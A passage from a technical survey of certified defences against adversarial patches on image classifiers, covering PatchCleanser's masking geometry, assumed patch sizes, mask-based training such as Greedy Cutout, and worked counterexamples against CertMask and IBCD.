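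The more serious problem is that the volunteers were not attackers. They were told to vary the distance and composition, so the patch sizes reflect how they framed their pictures. The photographs also show whole scenes, whereas a classifier often receives a crop around one object. Even the patches' designers had expected different sizes, since they optimised the patches for scales from 5% to 50% of the image.

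Larger patches also did more damage. In pooled figures from the published counts and rates, patches caused Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, to make a false detection in about 36% of the photographs where they covered less than 10% of the picture. The rate was 60% for medium-sized patches and 88% for the largest, though only 17 photographs had patches in the largest group. A defender who cares about successful attacks should give large patches more weight than their frequency alone suggests.

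For road signs, physical dimensions help in choosing a prior over patch size. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) digitally placed patches measured in inches on thousands of photographed signs, using standard US sign dimensions. A 10×10-inch patch covers about 6% of their largest rectangular sign and 23% of the smallest. This patch made an undefended Faster R-CNN miss or misclassify 10% of the large signs and 62% of the small signs it had detected without the patch.

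US stop signs come in widths of 24, 36 and 48 inches. In a tight 32×32 crop of the sign, a 10-inch sticker would be about 13, 9 or 7 pixels wide, respectively. All three are larger than the 5×5 patch usually used in CIFAR-10 comparisons, which corresponds to a sticker less than 6 inches wide on a 36-inch sign. So even a defender who knew the sticker's exact size would need a prior over several patch sizes, and for stop signs much of its mass should be on patches larger than 5×5.

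Practical limits can set the upper end of the prior's range. Hingun and colleagues point out that patches of 10×10 inches or more are likely to draw attention. For patches worn on clothing, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) sets the patch's side to half the shorter side of the box around the person, as a size someone could feasibly wear. Such a patch covers at most a quarter of the box. Both limits are judgements, and a determined attacker might exceed them.

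No one appears to have published an experiment on training a patch defence with a prior over patch sizes other than Metzen and Yatsura's, such as one based on how likely each size is. In recent certification papers, researchers chose their test sizes by convention. Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested MRCert on 16×16 and 32×32 patches because earlier papers had done so. For HiCert, Zhou and colleagues also tested patches with sides from 16 to 112 pixels in steps of 16 (0.5% to 25% of the image), but did not weight the sizes by how likely they are.

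## Masking defences that assume a largest patch size

A masking defence requires the defender to choose a largest patch size, called the assumed patch size, before classifying any image. The defender therefore can't spread the risk over several sizes, as a defender who trains with a prior can. Masking is still popular because it certifies many more images than voting does at the patch sizes researchers usually test. PatchCleanser is the best-known example, and most later masking defences reuse its algorithm.

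PatchCleanser works with any image classifier, since modern classifiers can usually recognise an image with a fair-sized square missing. If the defender applies enough different masks, each to a separate copy of the image, at least one copy will be free of the attacker's pixels. The other copies may get whatever label the attacker wants, so the defender needs a way to tell which label to trust.

### Two rounds of masking

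Before PatchCleanser processes any images, the defender prepares a covering mask set, a fixed list of masks placed so that wherever a patch up to the assumed size appears, at least one mask hides it completely.

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies each masked copy. If all the copies get the same label, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it notes the most common label. The masks that led to other labels are the dissenters.
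3. It takes each dissenter in turn, keeps that mask in place and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If all these two-mask copies get the dissenter's label, it returns that label.
4. If no dissenter passes, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose six masks give "cat", "cat", "dog", "cat", "cat" and "fox" on an attacked picture of a dog, and only the third mask hides the patch. "Cat" is the most common label, so the third and sixth masks are dissenters. Adding a second mask to the third still leaves a recognisable dog, so all the two-mask copies get "dog" and PatchCleanser returns that label. The sixth mask fails the test because adding the third mask hides the patch and changes the label to "dog".

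To certify a clean, labelled image, Xiang and colleagues check that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks. A mask can be paired with itself, so 36 masks require 666 checks, 630 with two different masks and 36 with a single mask.

If an image passes this check and the masks cover every allowed patch, PatchCleanser returns the right label whatever the attacker does. To prove this, let m* be the mask that hides the patch. Any copy masked with m* is identical to the clean image under the same masks, because m* hides all the changed pixels. The classifier therefore labels every such copy correctly.

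PatchCleanser can return a label at three points, and the label can't be wrong at any of them. The first-round copies can't all have the same wrong label, because the copy under m* has the right one. A dissenter with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because that round includes adding m*, which gives the right label. PatchCleanser also can't fall back on a wrong majority label. If the majority label were wrong, m* would be a dissenter whose two-mask copies all have the right label, so PatchCleanser would have returned that label in step 3.

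The second round can be slow, since an image may need all 666 copies if many of its first-round predictions differ from the majority. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant that eliminates conflicting masks one at a time. It needs at most one extra copy per mask and gives the same certificates, but its clean accuracy is slightly lower.

### How wide the masks must be

Consider one axis of the image, with masks m pixels wide starting at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, where s is the stride. The first mask ends at pixel m − 1, so it hides a patch of width p as long as the patch starts no later than pixel m − p. A patch that starts one pixel further along, at m − p + 1, sticks out. The second mask hides that patch if it starts no later than the patch does, which requires s ≤ m − p + 1. Rearranging gives the smallest mask that works:

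mask width = assumed size + stride − 1.

Each mask then fully covers a patch at any of s starting positions. A patch has n − p + 1 possible starting positions on an axis of n pixels, so k masks per axis need a stride of (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up. For a 224-pixel image, six masks per axis and an assumed patch size of 32 pixels, the stride is 193/6, rounded up to 33, and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the edge of the image. For an assumed patch size of 64 pixels, the stride is 27 and the masks are 90 pixels wide.

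The table gives the geometry for three assumed sizes, with the certified accuracy that Xiang and colleagues report for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Assumed size | Share of image | Stride | Mask width | Most of the image two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 2% | 33 | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 27 | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 25% | 19 | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

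Clean accuracy stays above 80% even with masks for 112×112 patches, and falls to chance level only when the assumed size reaches 192×192. A certificate requires the right label under every pair of masks, but a clean image can still be classified correctly when several masked predictions are wrong. A mask that hides a dog's head may produce a wrong label, but the prediction will seldom stay the same under every second mask, so PatchCleanser usually falls back on the majority label, which is correct.

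Using more masks allows a shorter stride and so smaller masks, but takes longer. With two masks per axis and an assumed patch size of 32 pixels, the masks are 128 pixels wide. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet images, this setting took 79 milliseconds per image and certified 44.3% of the images, while six masks per axis took 672 milliseconds and certified 62.2%. The unprotected transformer took 17 milliseconds. Reducing the stride to one pixel would shrink the masks to the assumed patch size, but would require 37,249 masks and about 694 million pairs of masks.

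Certified accuracy depends heavily on what is in the picture, because a wrong prediction under one pair of masks is enough to lose the certificate. It ranges from 4% to 100% across ImageNet classes and is generally lower for small objects, which a mask can hide completely. Road signs are an extreme case. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser's check to 32×32 pictures with 5×5 patches (2.4% of the image) and 9×9 masks. With an ordinarily trained network, the check certified none of 651 speed-limit signs, because masks over the centre hide the digits, and without them a 30 sign looks just like an 80. Training on masked images can help, but it can't recover digits that a mask hides completely.

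### When the assumed size is wrong

Xiang and colleagues describe the effect of overestimating the patch size as small, which is fair for clean accuracy but not for certified accuracy. A defender who assumes 64×64 patches when the attacker uses 32×32 loses 16 percentage points of certified accuracy, about a quarter of what the correct size would give.

Underestimating the patch size by a single pixel can break the proof. In a mask set built for 32×32 patches, one mask covers pixel columns 0 to 63 and the next covers columns 33 to 96. A patch 33 pixels wide that occupies columns 32 to 64 extends one column beyond the first mask on the right and one column beyond the second on the left. No other mask covers the whole patch either, so there is no m* and the proof fails.

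An attacker can do little with a single uncovered column of pixels, so PatchCleanser would probably still resist most patches that leave only one exposed. Underestimating the patch size by a larger margin is more serious. If a 64×64 patch starts 16 pixels from the top and left edges, the best-placed 64×64 mask hides only 48×48 of its pixels. At least 1,792 pixels of the patch stay visible in every masked copy, more than in the entire 32×32 patch the masks were designed to remove. If the attacker can use those pixels to get every first-round copy classified as "cat", PatchCleanser returns "cat" without running the second round.

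### Covering patches of unknown shape

A long strip can escape masks for 32×32 patches even if its area is much smaller. Xiang and colleagues handle unknown shape by combining masks for several rectangles. They consider every rectangle covering at most 1% of a 224×224 image, about 502 pixels, from strips one pixel high to a 22×22 square. Six larger rectangles are enough to contain them all:

| Patch height | Greatest possible width | Rectangle that contains it (height × width) |
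|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 224 | 5×224 |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12×83 |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23×38 |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39×20 |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84×12 |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224×5 |

A patch six pixels high, for example, can be at most 83 pixels wide (502/6, rounded down), so it fits in the second rectangle. The defender generates covering masks for all six rectangles, puts them into one set and runs the usual two rounds.

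On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any such rectangle, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square alone. Not knowing the shape therefore lowers certified accuracy by about 18 percentage points, even when the defender knows the maximum area. The 49.8% is still a strong guarantee because it allows the attacker to choose a different shape for each image, which BagCert's results for 24-pixel rectangles do not.

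### What one set of masks guarantees

PatchCleanser's published figures come from a new mask set at every size, so a fair comparison with BagCert has to fix the masks.

With fixed masks, the standard check has the same result for an image at every patch size up to the assumed one, so the certified-accuracy curve is flat up to that size and zero beyond it. The table shows this for ImageNet, using the published results for PatchCleanser and BagCert. The last two BagCert entries are inferred from the other results, since its certified accuracy cannot rise as patch size increases.

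| Defence | 1% of image | 2% (32×32) | 3% | 8% (64×64) | 25% (112×112) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, new masks for each size | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 46.1 | 20.5 |
| PatchCleanser, masks for 32×32 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PatchCleanser, masks for 64×64 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 0 |
| PatchCleanser, masks for 112×112 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| BagCert, one model | 27.8 | 22.7 | 18.0 | at most 18.0 | at most 18.0 |

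PatchCleanser still does better than BagCert on ImageNet in most cases where the patch is no larger than assumed. With masks for 64×64 patches, it certifies more than 45.3% of images at every size up to 64×64, and 45.3% is BagCert's accuracy without an attack. The exception is the extreme choice of masks for 112×112 patches, with which PatchCleanser certifies fewer images than BagCert at the two smallest sizes in the table. However, BagCert has no preset patch size above which it loses all its certificates. Against patches covering 3% of the image, for example, it certifies 18.0% of images, while PatchCleanser with masks for 32×32 patches certifies none.

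A defender with a prior over patch sizes can use it to choose the masks. The expected certified accuracy is the certified accuracy for patches up to the assumed size, multiplied by the probability that the patch is no larger than that. Masks for 64×64 patches have a higher expected accuracy than masks for 32×32 patches if widths of 33 to 64 pixels are more than about 35% as likely as widths up to 32. For example, if 60% of patches are at most 32 pixels wide, 30% are between 33 and 64, and 10% are larger, the expected certified accuracy is 37% with the 32×32 masks and 41% with the 64×64 masks.

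The line is flat partly because of the standard check. *PatchDEMUX*, which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, contains a version of the proof that treats each mask separately. A mask is safe for an image if the classifier gives the right label whenever that mask is combined with any mask in the set. A patch that fits under a safe mask cannot change PatchCleanser's answer. An image therefore has a certificate at size p if every p×p patch fits under at least one safe mask, even if other masks are unsafe.

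At the assumed size all the masks are necessary, so this check gives the same result as the standard one. At much smaller sizes, some masks are redundant. For example, the masks for 64×64 patches start at pixels 0, 27, 54, 81, 108 and 134 along each axis, but the four starting at 0, 54, 108 and 134 are enough to hide any patch 32 pixels wide. In two dimensions, 16 of the 36 masks are enough, so an image that fails only when two of the other 20 are combined would still be certified against 32×32 patches. The curve would stay flat from 64 down to 39 pixels and could rise at smaller sizes.

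A defender could go further and put the masks for 32×32 and 64×64 patches into one set. Under the standard check, this only adds pairs that might fail. Under the finer check, an image that fails only when two large masks are combined would still have a certificate for small patches. One mask of each size hides at most 24% of the image, while two large masks hide up to 32%. The defender would need 72 masks and have to check 2,628 pairs. No one appears to have measured certified accuracy for such a mixture, which would be the closest masking equivalent to training for several sizes at once.

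### Masking and voting with similar classifiers

Much of PatchCleanser's lead over BagCert may come from its stronger classifier. Comparisons between transformers are more informative. PatchCURE, which Xiang and colleagues developed after PatchCleanser, comes with such a comparison for 32×32 patches on ImageNet. PatchCleanser certified 61.1% of images and processed 2.1 images per second. The best voting defence, ECViT, certified 41.7% at about the same speed. (PatchCleanser's original 62.1% relied on a transformer pretrained on extra data.)

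In their work on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues ran a masking defence (a version of PatchCURE) and a voting defence on the same transformer.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16×16 patch (0.5% of image) | Certified, 32×32 patch (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 81.4–81.6% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% |

Masks sized for 32×32 patches also guarantee at least 53.4% accuracy against 16×16 patches, compared with 50.9% from voting. In this comparison, a defender who assumes a patch twice as wide as the real one still does better with masks, and voting does better only if the patch is larger than assumed.

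Masking probably leads because its classifier sees more of the image. Two 64×64 masks leave at least 84% of the image visible, whereas a voter that sees a column 19 pixels wide has only 8%. This advantage shrinks as the assumed patch size grows, and masks for 112×112 patches may leave only 35% visible.

### Masking features to save time

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole classifier on every masked copy of the image. PatchCURE splits the network in two. The first part has small receptive fields and runs once on the unmasked image. PatchCURE then masks the resulting feature grid instead of the pixels, so only the second part has to run again for each mask.

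The defender converts the assumed patch size from pixels to features, much as for votes. If receptive fields are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch of width p can affect up to (p + r − 1)/s features along each axis, rounded up. With r = 17 and s = 8, a 32-pixel patch affects up to 6 features along each axis and a 64-pixel patch up to 10. The defender then builds a covering mask set for that many features, and PatchCleanser's proof applies to the feature grid as it did to the image.

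Moving the split changes the balance between speed and accuracy. The most accurate version certifies 61.6% of ImageNet images against 32×32 patches, with 82.5% clean accuracy, but processes only 2 images per second. A fast version processes 182 images per second, close to an undefended transformer's 192. It certifies 47.1% of images, with 76.3% clean accuracy.

That fast version uses receptive fields that run the full height of the image, so it has the same weakness against wide patches as column smoothing. Another fast version, with 32×32 receptive fields, certifies almost as many images (46.8%) against square patches and loses less certified accuracy as patches grow. It should also cope better with other shapes, but its clean accuracy is only 71.3%. The defence still has to assume a patch size, and Xiang and colleagues list relaxing that requirement as future work.

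### Images with several labels, and robots

A classifier for images with several kinds of object, such as a street scene with a dog, a bicycle and several people, outputs yes or no for each class. *PatchDEMUX* runs PatchCleanser separately on each of these outputs, using the same masked copies of the image for all classes. It then counts the correct outputs that no patch can change.

Adding up the failures class by class is too pessimistic, because the attacker has only one patch. For example, a patch at the bottom left might hide the dog or the bicycle from the classifier, while only a patch at the top could hide the people. The classifier would still find at least one of the three labels wherever the attacker put the patch. Accounting for this raised certified average precision on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, from 41.8% to 44.9% for patches covering about 2% of the image. Average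 precision on unattacked images was 85.3%, compared with 91.1% without the defence. These figures measure precision across many labels and are not comparable with certified accuracy.

*CertVLA* (2026) extends covering masks to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It also assumes a bound on the patch's size.

### CertMask and the missing proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest certified accuracy in this line of work, at 75.5% on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image and 74.0% for 3%, using a single round of masking. The method assumes a known patch size, and the paper suggests unknown sizes as future work.

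A more basic problem is that the paper doesn't prove that CertMask returns the right label. CertMask arranges its masks so that k of them hide any patch, with k = 6 in the main results. If the masked copies disagree and some label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. The paper's four theorems establish when a mask hides a patch and how many masks the defender needs, but they don't cover this rule for choosing the label.

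An attacker could defeat this rule with a patch that fails to change the label of one copy in which it is visible. Suppose the model labels the six copies that hide the patch "dog", and labels all the others "cat" except one, which it also labels "dog". "Dog" now appears seven times instead of six, so the rule doesn't apply and CertMask returns "cat". This could easily happen, because the model will often still give the right label when a mask leaves only a sliver of the patch visible.

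CertMask's reported figures are close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues obtained for Minority Reports, an older defence that uses one round of masks and guarantees only detection of an attack. They may likewise measure how often the classifier is right under every mask applied on its own, which is not enough to guarantee recovery. The claimed saving in time is also doubtful, because the paper's formula requires at least 1,176 masks for 32×32 patches, more than the 666 masked copies PatchCleanser needs in its worst case.

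Excluding CertMask, the highest published certified accuracy for 32×32 patches on ImageNet seems to be 64.9%, which Lyu and colleagues quote for a transformer specially trained on masked images. For larger patches, PatchCleanser's original results of 46.1% at 64×64 and 20.5% at 112×112 still appear to be the highest.

### Certificates for images that already carry a patch

For a picture without a label, the obvious substitute for PatchCleanser's check is to test whether the classifier's prediction on every two-mask copy matches its prediction on the unmasked picture. If a patch makes the unmasked prediction wrong, masking the patch restores the correct one, provided the clean original would have passed the test. That masked copy then disagrees with the unmasked picture, so the patched picture fails, even though a certificate would be most useful for such pictures.

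MRCert avoids this problem by using more masks. If no pair of masks changes the unmasked prediction, it returns that prediction. Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which adding any two more does not change the prediction, and returns the label predicted with that mask. This first mask has presumably hidden a patch. MRCert certifies this label only if adding any three more masks leaves it unchanged, because the proof has to allow for a second patch in addition to the first.

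Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images. Among the attacked images that fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% with 16×16 patches and 24.8% with 32×32 patches. PatchCURE could not certify any of them. The tradeoff is that MRCert certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE (39.5% compared with 53.4% for 32×32 patches).

MRCert is also more sensitive to the assumed patch size. It can guarantee in advance that every patched version of an image will get a certificate only if the classifier is right under every combination of four masks. PatchCURE needs the same condition to withstand two patches at once, and Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches of 48×48 pixels. With the same classifier, MRCert's guarantee for patched inputs must therefore fail on all of those images once the assumed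 patch size reaches 48×48, or 4.6% of the image. A defender who wants certificates on live images has much less room to overestimate the patch size.

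## Training classifiers to tolerate masks of several sizes

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under all 666 pairs of its 36 masks. Unlike training for a voting defence, which widens the vote margin, training for a masking defence has to teach the classifier to recognise objects with parts missing, usually by blanking out parts of the training images.

High average accuracy on masked images is not enough, because each certificate depends on the worst pair of masks. If a classifier got one masked copy in a thousand wrong, and its errors fell at random, it would get all 666 copies right for only 51% of images. Real errors cluster on the harder images, so the actual share would be higher.

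### Random Cutout

The standard training method began as a way to improve ordinary accuracy. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, blanked out a square of fixed size around a random pixel in each training image so that networks would learn to use the whole image. This reduced a large network's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 3.9% to 3.1%. The best square was 16×16 pixels on CIFAR-10 (25% of the image) but only 8×8 on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are harder to tell apart. Much larger squares made accuracy worse than no masking.

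For PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues placed two 128×128 masks at random on each 224×224 training image. The table shows certified accuracy with and without this training. The patches cover 2% of the image for ImageNet and 2.4% for the other datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits.

| Classifier and dataset | Without Cutout | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ImageNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
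| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.9% | 65.3% |
| Vision transformer, SVHN | 18.4% | 71.7% |

Clean accuracy also rose, by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The transformer gained little on ImageNet, probably because it already classified images with missing regions well.

Two random Cutout masks cover about 42% of the image on average, while the two masks used in certification for 32×32 patches cover at most 16%. If classifiers trained with Cutout still fail, it is probably because random masks seldom land where they are most likely to cause a misclassification.

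### Searching for the worst masks

In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers trained with random Cutout misclassified some masked images in which the object was still easy to recognise. They therefore trained on the masks that most impaired classification, reselecting them for each image throughout training.

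Finding the worst of 666 pairs takes 666 forward passes (runs of the classifier on one image), which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Greedy Cutout instead tries each of the 36 masks alone, keeps the one with the highest cross-entropy loss, and then tries the other 35 as a second mask, for a total of 71 passes. It can miss the worst pair, since two masks may be harmless separately but together hide the whole object.

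The multi-size version reduces the search to 26 passes by using two sets of masks, nine that are 100 pixels wide and 36 that are 69 pixels wide. Four small masks together cover each large one.

1. Try each large mask and keep the one with the highest loss (nine passes).
2. Try the four small masks that cover it and keep the worst (four passes).
3. With that small mask in place, add each large mask in turn and keep the worst (nine passes).
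4. Try the four small masks that cover this second large mask and keep the worst (four passes).

The search produces two training images, one with two large masks and one with two small masks. Despite the method's name, both mask sets are designed for the same 39×39 patch (3% of the image). The masks differ in width only because one set contains fewer masks.

The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with 36 masks, first for random Cutout and then for multi-size Greedy Cutout. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network.

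| Classifier | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 65.2%, 65.6% | 61.2%, 63.1% | 58.1%, 62.3% |
| ResNet | 59.2%, 63.9% | 54.3%, 58.9% | 50.9%, 56.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 63.1%, 66.5% | 58.3%, 61.8% | 55.0%, 59.4% |

The transformer's certified accuracy rises by 0.4, 1.9 and 4.2 percentage points as the patch grows, while its clean accuracy falls by between 1.1 and 1.4 points. At the smallest size, the gain doesn't justify the loss. That gain also depends on the baseline, because Xiang and colleagues' original transformer certified 66.4% of images against 1% patches, more than the Greedy Cutout version. The convolutional networks gain at least three points of certified accuracy at every size.

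Choosing masks by their actual loss also worked better than choosing them with a heat map of important regions. With nine masks and 3% patches on ImageNet, a ResNet certified 45.1% of images after training on random masks from the two sets, 46.9% with masks guided by the heat map, and 51.2% with multi-size Greedy Cutout. An exhaustive search over the nine large masks reached only 51.6%. DeVries and Taylor had found that targeted masks were no better than random ones, but they measured ordinary accuracy, which does not depend on the worst case.

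In *PatchDEMUX*, the masking defence for images with several labels, training on masked images raised certified average precision by six to seven points. *PatchDEMUX* reports that Greedy Cutout gained almost one point more than random Cutout. The experiments left out the multi-size version because the masks were difficult to decompose. Dividing a large mask into four small ones can fail. For 32×32 patches on a 224×224 image, the middle large mask spans pixels 65 to 160 along each axis, and no two small masks cover that whole span.

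### Transfer between mask sizes

A defender who doesn't know the patch size may want to train one classifier and choose the certification masks later. Saha and colleagues trained on each mask set and certified with both, though they did not set out to test this approach. The table shows certified accuracy for patches covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image and 3% of an ImageNet image.

| Training masks | ResNet, CIFAR-10, 9 large masks | ResNet, CIFAR-10, 36 small masks | Transformer, ImageNet, 9 large masks | Transformer, ImageNet, 36 small masks |
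|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, large | 72.0% | 77.4% | 52.7% | 56.7% |
| Random, small | 65.5% | 73.8% | 50.6% | 56.7% |
| Random, both | 71.0% | 77.1% | 52.7% | 58.3% |
| Greedy, large | 79.4% | 84.1% | 58.3% | 61.2% |
| Greedy, small | 78.5% | 84.9% | 56.6% | 63.8% |
| Greedy, both | 79.2% | 84.3% | 57.7% | 62.3% |

With random training on CIFAR-10, large masks work better than small ones, even when the defender certifies with small masks (77.4% against 73.8%). A large mask is more likely to cover an important part of the image by chance. On ImageNet, large and small training masks give the same result when the defender certifies with small masks.

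A greedy search already puts the masks in damaging places, so extra width helps less. Training with masks the same size as the certification masks then usually works best, except for the transformer on CIFAR-10. For the transformer on ImageNet, training on the wrong size lowers the result by 1.7 points if the training masks are too small and 2.6 if they are too large. Training on both sizes is at most 1.5 points worse than training on the better single size. This advantage is modest, and part of it may come from showing the classifier two masked copies of each image instead of one.

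These results are also relevant to unknown patch size, because patch size affects the classifier only through the masks. With six masks per axis, a defence against 76×76 patches (12% of the image) would use masks 100 pixels wide, the same width as the large masks in the experiment. Training on large masks and certifying with small ones therefore resembles preparing for 76×76 patches and then deploying against 39×39. The reverse comparison is weaker, because a real defence against 76×76 patches would have to pass the check with 36 large masks, and the experiment used nine.

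The results for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image test transfer over a narrow range of mask widths, because the masks only widen from about 56 to 69 pixels as the patch area triples. Saha and colleagues also certified with sets of 16 and 25 masks, about 85 and 76 pixels wide respectively, that the classifier had not seen in training. Greedy Cutout still helped, though both widths lie between the two used in training.

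Voting defences transfer in a similar way. Salman and colleagues trained a transformer on 19-pixel-wide columns of ImageNet images, then used 37-pixel-wide columns for the vote without retraining. Clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, and certified accuracy against 32×32 patches stayed at about 38%. On CIFAR-10, however, wider columns raised clean accuracy but sharply lowered certified accuracy.

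On this evidence, a defender who trains with random masks should choose large ones, and one who has enough compute for a greedy search should include several sizes. Whether this holds for much larger patches is unknown, since no one appears to have tested Greedy Cutout with the 130-pixel-wide masks for 112×112 patches. A classifier that tolerates large masks may also fail on smaller ones, because their edges fall in different places and may cause new errors, so the defender still has to run the check for each mask set.

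### Traffic signs and the central symbol

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026) presents a method for training classifiers of road signs, where a mask can hide the central symbol. The tests use a German dataset with 43 kinds of sign. A small network with ordinary training misclassified about 3% of images with a mask at the border, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four central masks. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the images with this network.

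Mask-aware training covers every training image with a random pair of the defence's own 36 masks. It draws one mask uniformly from all 36. It draws the other from the 16 masks nearest the centre half the time and from all 36 otherwise, so each inner mask is 3.25 times as likely as each outer one to be chosen in this draw.

This raised certified accuracy against patches covering 2.4% of the image from 4.8% to 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and from 1.7% to 53.5% for the small network. Clean accuracy with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7% for the ResNet-50 and from 93.8% to 93.2% for the small network.

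The test covered 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, one patch size and one training run per setting. The sample's margin of error is about two points, so neither sampling nor an unlucky run is likely to explain a 55-point gain. The lack of a comparison with random or Greedy Cutout is a bigger weakness. Random Cutout raised a ResNet's certified accuracy on the house-number digits from 0.9% to 65.3%, which suggests that any training with masks might produce most of the gain on signs, even without the bias towards the centre.

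The paper also gives no separate result for speed-limit signs after mask-aware training. None of these signs had a certificate before the training. If a mask hides all the digits, the classifier can only answer correctly by relying on something else in the picture, and that cue could fail on a different road.

### The prior implied by the training masks

Any distribution of training masks gives some sizes more weight than others, as a prior does in a margin loss. In Random Cutout, the weights depend partly on how the image border clips the masks. Along each axis, a 128-pixel mask centred on a random pixel of a 224-pixel image fits completely 43% of the time. Otherwise the border shortens it, to as little as 64 pixels. Training therefore covers widths from those needed for 32×32 patches to nearly those needed for 112×112 patches, but the narrower masks appear only at the edges. DeVries and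 Taylor found that letting masks overhang the border was critical to good performance, and they attributed this to some training images being left nearly whole.

An explicit prior over patch sizes could be added to worst-case training. Let w(p) be the probability that the defender will need masks for patch size p, and h(p) the highest cross-entropy loss on an image under any pair of those masks. The expected loss is

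L = Σ_p w(p) h(p).

If the classifier is wrong under some pair, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so h(p) is at least log 2. L divided by log 2 is therefore at least the probability that the image fails the standard check. A hinge loss bounds a pass-or-fail loss on votes from above in the same way.

The bound requires the true worst pair of masks, and a greedy search only approximates it. Training on uniformly random pairs averages the loss over all pairs, which gives a much weaker guarantee. An image that fails on just one of 666 pairs has no certificate, but its average loss can be only about 0.001.

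A classifier trained on several mask sizes still needs one mask set when it runs, unlike a network trained with BagCert's margin loss. But the defender can change the assumed patch size later without retraining.

If the deployed defence used the combined set of 72 masks for 32×32 and 64×64 patches, a plain greedy search would take 143 passes per training image, about twice as many as for 36 masks. Training would then include images covered by one mask of each size, which the multi-size version of Greedy Cutout never trains on.

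## Estimating the patch size from the attacked image

A masking defence works less well if it assumes a patch size that is too small or too large, so an obvious idea is to measure the patch in the incoming image. Yang and colleagues objected that certified defences need to be given the patch size, and proposed an iterative black-box certified defence (IBCD) that estimates the size by masking and then runs PatchCleanser for that size.

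### Shrinking the masks until they fail

If a mask hides the whole patch, the classifier should still give the right label when any second mask is added. If every mask is too small, part of the patch stays visible in every masked copy of the image and may keep causing errors. IBCD therefore searches for the width at which masking stops working.

1. It classifies the unmasked image, then a copy under each of the largest masks. If all the labels match, it treats the image as clean and returns a size of zero.
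2. Otherwise, it takes each mask that changed the label and adds every mask of the same width as a second mask. If all these two-mask copies agree, it records their label as the true one.
3. It repeats the double masking with narrower and narrower masks.
4. It stops when no first mask produces agreement, or when the copies agree on a label other than the recorded one. The previous mask width is the estimate.

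The search still needs an upper limit on the patch size, because the first masks have to hide any possible patch. Yang and colleagues assume the patch covers at most a quarter of the image, or 112×112 pixels on ImageNet. To save time, they use only masks that overlap the one that hid the patch in later rounds. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of searches for a 7×7 patch (4.8% of the image) from 286 to 138.

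### A patch that the search underestimates

Yang and colleagues present a theorem that at least one first mask produces agreement if and only if the masks are at least as large as the patch. The "if" part comes from PatchCleanser's proof, so it holds only for images that pass PatchCleanser's check. The "only if" part also assumes that any visible pixel of the patch causes an error, but an attacker can use a patch for which this is false.

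Suppose a classifier adds up the values of 12 pixels in a row, numbered 0 to 11, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" otherwise. The clean image shows a dog, and all its pixels are zero. Masks set pixels to zero, so every masked copy is labeled "dog", and the image passes PatchCleanser's check for any mask set.

The attacker changes pixels 6–9 to 1, 2, −2 and 1. The total is now 2, so the classifier outputs "cat".

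Suppose IBCD tries masks 6, 4 and 2 pixels wide, starting at every second pixel. At widths 6 and 4, at least one mask hides the whole patch, and the two-mask copies agree on "dog". At width 2, no mask can hide the whole four-pixel patch, so by the theorem, the copies should disagree. But the mask over pixels 6 and 7 leaves −2 and 1 visible, which add up to −1, so the label is "dog", and adding any second mask of this width doesn't change it. IBCD therefore estimates the patch size as 2, half the true size.

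PatchCleanser then prepares for 2-pixel patches. With six masks, its usual formula gives a stride of 2 and a mask width of 3.

| Pixels under the mask | Patch values still visible | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1, 2, −2, 1 | 2 | cat |
| 2–4 | 1, 2, −2, 1 | 2 | cat |
| 4–6 | 2, −2, 1 | 1 | cat |
| 6–8 | 1 | 1 | cat |
| 8–10 | 1, 2 | 3 | cat |
| 9–11 | 1, 2, −2 | 1 | cat |

The classifier labels all six copies "cat", so PatchCleanser returns the wrong label without running its second round. With masks for 4-pixel patches, it would have returned "dog". Underestimating the patch size therefore lets the attack succeed on a certified image.

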